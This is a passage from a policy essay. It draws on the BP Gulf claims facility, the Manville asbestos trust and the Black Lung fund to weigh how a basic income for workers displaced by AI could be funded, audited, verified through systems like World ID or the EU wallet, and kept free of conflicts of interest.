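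### BP's claims facility

American law requires the company responsible for an oil spill to set up a procedure for paying claims. BP first hired claims adjusters to do this. In June 2010 the White House announced that BP would put $20 billion into a fund, and that Kenneth Feinberg would administer it independently. Feinberg, a lawyer, had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks.

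CBS News reported that BP paid Feinberg's firm $850,000 a month. The fee rose to $1.25 million as the firm's duties grew, according to the radio programme The World (2013). Feinberg asked Michael Mukasey, a former US attorney general, to review the arrangement. ABA Journal's *Feinberg Firm Gets a Reasonable $850K a Month* reports that Mukasey's firm found the fee reasonable, partly because Feinberg's firm had added staff and turned down other work. But many claimants cared less about the size of the fee than about who paid it. A Louisiana shrimp processor told CBS News he had no doubt that Feinberg was "working for BP".

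Judge Carl Barbier largely agreed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2011). BP had chosen Feinberg, with the White House's approval, and negotiated his fee every quarter. His firm had promised to follow BP's code of conduct and to give BP all the information it gathered from claimants, with no limits on how BP used it. To get a final payment, claimants had to give up their right to sue BP and every other company that might be liable. Feinberg had publicly told people that they didn't need a lawyer.

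Barbier accepted that BP did not control how Feinberg evaluated individual claims, though he cited press reports that BP had ordered one $10 million claim to be paid without a review. He told Feinberg and his staff to stop calling themselves neutral or completely independent. They also had to tell claimants that they were acting for BP, and that claimants could consult a lawyer and could go to court instead. Under the order, BP still paid Feinberg and received the claimants' data.

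A flat fee gave Feinberg no direct reward for making low offers, but BP still benefited from them. Suppose a fishing business had lost $60,000 and could recover all of it in court after three years. An owner who can't pay this month's bills might accept $25,000 now, which would save BP $35,000.

Two months after the order, Claims Journal (2011) cited Reuters calculations that the facility had paid 67% of claimants who gave up the right to sue, but 17% of those who sought interim payments and kept that right. Mississippi's attorney general accused Feinberg of delaying or denying payments to people who wouldn't give it up. The comparison is uneven because claimants who gave up the right to sue could take a fixed sum with almost no further paperwork.

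The Justice Department later hired the accounting firm BDO to check the facility's work. BDO (2012) reviewed tens of thousands of files and searched a database of over a million claims, which led to $64 million in extra payments for about 7,300 claimants, or roughly $8,800 each. An audit that tests only whether staff followed the rules, as BDO's did, can correct individual payments but can't detect an unfair formula.

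The facility's main advantage was speed. By March 2012, before any trial had taken place, it had paid about $6.1 billion to 221,000 of its 574,000 claimants, according to Insurance Journal (2012). That month BP agreed to settle with a large group of plaintiffs, and Barbier ordered that a new administrator replace Feinberg. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana then supervised the payments. BP challenged how the new administrator calculated losses until the US Supreme Court declined to hear its case in 2014. A funder may well resist a judge it didn't choose, so the law has to make the judge's decisions binding.

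### The Manville trust

Johns-Manville made asbestos products for over a century and filed for bankruptcy in 1982, when it faced more than 16,500 lawsuits. A bankruptcy court created a trust to take over the claims and appointed its trustees. Smith (1990), who ran the trust as executive director, explains in *Resolving Asbestos Claims* why the trust could not keep its promises.

The plan promised every claimant full compensation. In 1982 planners had expected about 50,000 claims at $40,000 each, or $2 billion in total. By January 1991 more than 170,000 people had filed. At the trust's early average of $41,150 per claim, this would have cost $7 billion. Later claims were probably cheaper, but the trust had started with assets worth only $2.05 billion, as Austern (2002) told the US Senate.

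The first claimants received a much larger share of their claims than later ones. The trust paid over $600 million in its first year to fewer than 15,000 people, many of them very ill. Then the money ran short and the courts halted payments. Under new rules, claimants received 10% of the value of their claims, and from 2001 only 5%, according to Lederer (2005). Someone with a claim worth $41,150 would have received all of it in 1989, but only $2,058 in 2002.

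The trustees' independence gave them no power to demand more money, though it did not cause the shortage. The plan required them to treat present and future victims equally but gave them no way to reserve money for people who had not yet fallen ill. A fund for displaced workers would have the same problem if it paid generously in 2028 and far more people lost their jobs in 2035.

The trust also depended financially on the company whose victims it compensated. It held half of Manville's ordinary shares, with the right to raise this to 80%, and was the company's largest creditor. The OpenAI Foundation depends on OpenAI's share price in much the same way. The Manville trust's trustees faced restrictions on selling its assets. A trust for displaced workers would be more independent if it received cash or could sell its shares early.

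### The Black Lung fund

The Black Lung fund pays disabled miners when no mine operator is liable or the liable operator doesn't pay. Coal companies finance it through a tax of $1.10 per ton from underground mines and $0.55 per ton from surface mines, up to 4.4% of the sale price. Congress sets the tax and Labor Department officials decide the claims, so the companies control neither.

The tax has not raised enough to keep the fund out of debt. *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the fund had borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979. In 2008 the government forgave $6.4 billion of the debt and refinanced another $6.5 billion. In 2027 the fund will owe $291 million in interest, about $2.50 for every dollar it pays in benefits. The Labor Department expects the tax to cover administrative costs and 44% of benefits, but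 none of the interest.

Coal production has fallen while miners who fell ill years ago still need support. The tax rates per ton have never exceeded their 1986 level, while consumer prices have roughly tripled. The rates fell by more than half in 2019 and again for nine months in 2022, because Congress had let temporary increases expire (Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo, 2023, *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund*). The coal industry had lobbied against the higher tax, according to *US coal miners lobby Congress to fund Black Lung Trust Fund*. A tax set by law is harder to escape than a pledge, but companies can still work to weaken it.

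Despite its debt, the fund has kept paying benefits, because Congress lets it borrow whatever it needs for them and taxpayers stand behind it. The Manville trust had no outside backer, and in 2002 it paid claimants 5% of the value it assigned to their injuries. Taxpayer backing protects recipients well, but it also means that the public ends up paying much of a bill meant for the industry.

### Checking the data and setting the tax

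Outsiders could check a frontier developer's displacement figures in much the same way that BDO audited the Gulf Coast Claims Facility for the Justice Department. The government chose BDO after consulting the Gulf states, and the facility opened its files. An auditor of AI usage data could draw a random sample of conversations and check the developer's labels. Estimating a share of about 5% to within 0.2 percentage points would require roughly 46,000 conversations, making the audit about as large as BDO's. The auditors could work inside the developer's systems and take away only totals, which would protect users' privacy fairly well.

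A public statistics agency should write the definitions, because an auditor who only checks whether the company followed its own rules would miss the most important choices. The agency would also need legal power to demand data on business accounts, where much of the displacement may show up.

For raising money, a tax has a clear advantage over a windfall clause or a founder's pledge because companies can't opt out. Setting the rate is harder. Before Congress created the coal tax, it considered letting the Labor Department adjust the rate so that the tax always covered the fund's costs. If a million displaced workers each received $12,000 a year and AI companies had $300 billion in taxable revenue, a 4% tax would cover the payments. If the number of workers then doubled and revenue stayed the same, an adjustable rate would rise to 8%, while a fixed 4% rate would leave the fund $12 billion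 short every year.

An adjustable rate would give developers even more reason to dispute the count of displaced workers. It could also rise beyond what a declining industry, such as coal, can pay. A reasonable compromise is to let the rate rise automatically up to a legal maximum and have the government cover any remaining shortfall.

The Black Lung programme also avoids most arguments about which mine made someone ill, because the last operator to employ the miner usually pays. It would be at least as hard to work out which AI model displaced a translator. A tax on all developers in proportion to revenue would remove the need to work that out, though a company that displaces many people would pay the same rate as one that displaces few.

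### Many issuers, but one list

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative to a single identity network. A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, and websites can't use it to track that person across services. World ID is one way to do this, but a government could issue such a credential to anyone with a passport or tax number, without an eye scan.

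Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who counts as a person online. Someone who distrusts the government could use a private issuer, and someone whose irises scan badly could use one that accepts documents. A person could obtain five credentials from five issuers, but this hardly matters to a website trying to stop one operator from running 10,000 accounts.

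Three of the 32 authors worked at OpenAI. Their support for having many issuers is mildly reassuring, since it would not help Altman's network dominate. Another author worked at a16z crypto, part of an investment firm that has backed Tools for Humanity.

A person with five credentials could collect a basic income five times. Issuers that all scanned irises could compare their iris codes privately to find duplicates, as the parties holding World's split codes do now. But an issuer that scans irises and one that checks passports have no common data to compare.

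A fund therefore needs one list of who has claimed, though several companies could compete to enrol people on it. American phone numbers work roughly this way. Rival phone companies share registers run by a neutral administrator, so customers can keep their number when they switch company. Lockheed Martin used to own the administrator, but sold it in 1999 because it was about to buy a telecommunications company. A government could likewise bar anyone who owns or runs a frontier developer from controlling the list of recipients.

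### The EU's wallet and Brazil's Pix

A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by late December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official documents and can prove a single fact about its owner, such as being over 18. It is free and voluntary for individuals. States can build the app themselves or approve private ones, so the organisation that vouches for people's identity does not have to supply the software.

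Italy began offering a national wallet in 2024, while Germany scheduled its launch for January 2027, just after the deadline. The wallet does not prevent double claims across borders either, since a person with two nationalities might hold two. Cryptographers have warned that organisations could link someone's uses of the wallet by comparing the digital signatures they receive. World's zero-knowledge proofs protect better against such linking.

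Brazil already has a strong public alternative for payments. Its central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020, and it runs the central system and sets the rules while commercial banks and payment apps compete for customers. Individuals generally pay nothing to send money. A person can register a phone number or tax number as a payment address and move it to another bank. If a fund paid a basic income through such a system, a recipient who disliked her bank could switch to another and keep receiving the income. South Africans could not easily do this when CPS paid their grants.

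Pix has its own conflict of interest, because the central bank that runs it also regulates its competitors. In June 2020, five months before Pix opened, the bank suspended WhatsApp's new payment service about a week after its launch. The bank said it needed to assess the risks to competition and privacy, and approved transfers the following year. It was reasonable to worry about a company as large as WhatsApp's owner, but the decision would have been easier to trust if a separate regulator had made it.

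### Appeals that pay people in the meantime

The Black Lung programme has a useful model for appeals. A Labor Department examiner makes the first decision, and the miner or the company can then take the case to an administrative law judge, a review board and finally a federal court. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026) found that parties had appealed against 40% of approved claims. A Labor Department official said most of these appeals came from the companies liable for the benefits. When a company appeals, the programme's fund generally pays the miner until the case ends.

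The model also has faults. The first decision took a median of 0.7 years. A miner whose claim is denied at that stage gets nothing unless he wins on appeal, and a miner who receives interim payments but later loses may have to repay them.

A basic income fund could go further and pay everyone who appeals against a rejected scan until the appeal is decided. Suppose a system with a million people rejects 1,000 newcomers, of whom 900 are cheats and 100 are honest. Paying all of them $1,000 a month for three months would give the cheats $2.7 million, or $27,000 for each honest person protected. The $2.7 million is less than 0.1% of what the fund would pay out in those months. If officials decided appeals within a week, the cost would fall to about $2,100 for each honest person.

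The officials who decide appeals should have a budget that neither the operator nor the AI companies can cut. Feinberg's fee came up for negotiation every quarter, an arrangement that makes even an honest judge harder to trust.

### World's plan to give up control

World's answer to worries about its power is to publish its code, put a foundation in charge and eventually let users govern the network. Open code helps outsiders find errors and lets competitors build on World's work. It offers less protection against lock-in, because a rival could copy the software but would start with an empty register, and World's users would have to enrol again.

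Unlike Tools for Humanity, the World Foundation has no shareholders. But in 2023 most of its directors had been early employees of the company, and it has paid the company in WLD. A foundation is a better check on a company when its directors come from elsewhere and could hire a different contractor.

Users have no known binding vote on how the foundation spends its tokens or who sits on its board. If World weighted votes by WLD holdings, insiders would easily outvote users, because World allotted investors and the initial team over twice as many tokens as users have probably received so far.

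World could instead give each verified person one vote, which few other crypto projects can do. This would be much fairer to users, but whoever ran the uniqueness check would also control who could vote. Most people would probably not vote on technical questions, so a small organised group could still decide them.

Control also depends on who holds the upgrade keys, which allow the running software to be replaced. Small groups of key holders can change the core contracts of World's blockchain. This is common for young blockchains because someone has to be able to fix a dangerous error quickly. Tools for Humanity develops the software that runs on the Orbs. A vote by users would have little effect if the key holders could ignore it.

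World has divided custody of its iris data much more than it has divided the power to make decisions. It has named the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, a research centre at Berkeley and the software company Nethermind among the parties that hold the split iris codes. These organisations have their own reputations to protect, but they only carry out the comparison and don't choose the threshold for a match or hear appeals.

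### Disclosure, recusal, blind trusts and sale

The remedies so far separate institutions. A person who holds two roles, as Altman does, can also reduce his own conflict of interest. The four usual methods vary widely in strength.

**Disclosure** is the easiest option. Altman could publish his stake in Tools for Humanity and his holdings of WLD, so outsiders could judge how much he stands to gain. But disclosure doesn't change the incentive. After Barbier's order, claimants knew that Feinberg acted for BP, but those who needed money quickly still had to deal with him.

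**Recusal** means staying out of a decision. A stricter version than the one Altman described for Helion would also bar him from suggesting a partner, attending meetings about the partnership or receiving reports on the talks. The employees making the decision would still know what their chief executive owned. Recusal works best for an occasional contract. If World paid displaced workers, almost every major product decision at OpenAI could affect it, and Altman could not recuse himself from all of those decisions and still run the company.

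In a **blind trust**, a trustee manages a person's investments without telling him what he owns. This works for someone with shares in many listed companies, because the trustee can replace them without his knowledge. It does little for a founder who puts in a large stake in his own start-up. He knows the stake is there until the trustee sells it, and lock-ups or a lack of buyers may delay the sale for years.

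**Divestment**, or selling the stake, removes the financial interest, but the sale could hurt other holders. Someone with 2% of all WLD would have 200 million tokens to sell, as many as World now releases in about 69 days. Selling gradually or giving the tokens to users would avoid some of the damage. Investors might also lose confidence in a young company whose founder sold his stake. That is a fair reason to delay divestment until the network can survive without him, but not to delay it indefinitely.

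Selling his stake would not remove Altman's wish to see his project succeed, so a government that wanted to pay displaced workers through World should also require him to step down as chairman of Tools for Humanity. Disclosure and strict recusal would probably be enough for an ordinary contract to verify Zoom users.

### What public control would cost

Governments are slow. The European Commission proposed its identity wallet in June 2021, five and a half years before the deadline for offering it. Over that time, a displaced worker waiting for $1,000 a month would miss $66,000. A private network that already works could be worth using temporarily, provided the contract had an end date and the government was preparing a replacement. South Africa's experience suggests that governments fail to prepare the replacement.

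A public system could also give officials too much power over people's lives. In February 2022 Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze the accounts of people involved in trucker protests, without a court order. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that invoking those powers had been unjustified. Someone who lived on a state income could be even more vulnerable, because the government could stop the payment as well as freeze the account. World's zero-knowledge proofs would make it harder to single out recipients for their opinions, and a public system could adopt them too.

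Another problem is that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and stateless people may have no government willing to provide one. World can enrol an adult without asking for a passport, which is an advantage over the EU's wallet. A public fund could accept iris scans from people who have no documents, but that would bring back the risk of double claims.

Politicians can also abuse a payment system for their own gain. In October 2022, between the two rounds of Brazil's presidential election, the bank Caixa began lending to welfare recipients and collecting repayments directly from their benefits. Repayments could take up to 40% of a person's benefit. Net1's companies had done much the same in South Africa, but Caixa was state-owned and Brazil's president was seeking re-election.

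Public ownership alone would therefore not be enough. The agency that pays the income should not also sell loans, and a ministry that holds AI shares should not measure how many jobs AI has displaced. Recipients would also need a right to the money, and a court would have to be able to enforce that right against the government, as South Africa's Constitutional Court did in 2017.
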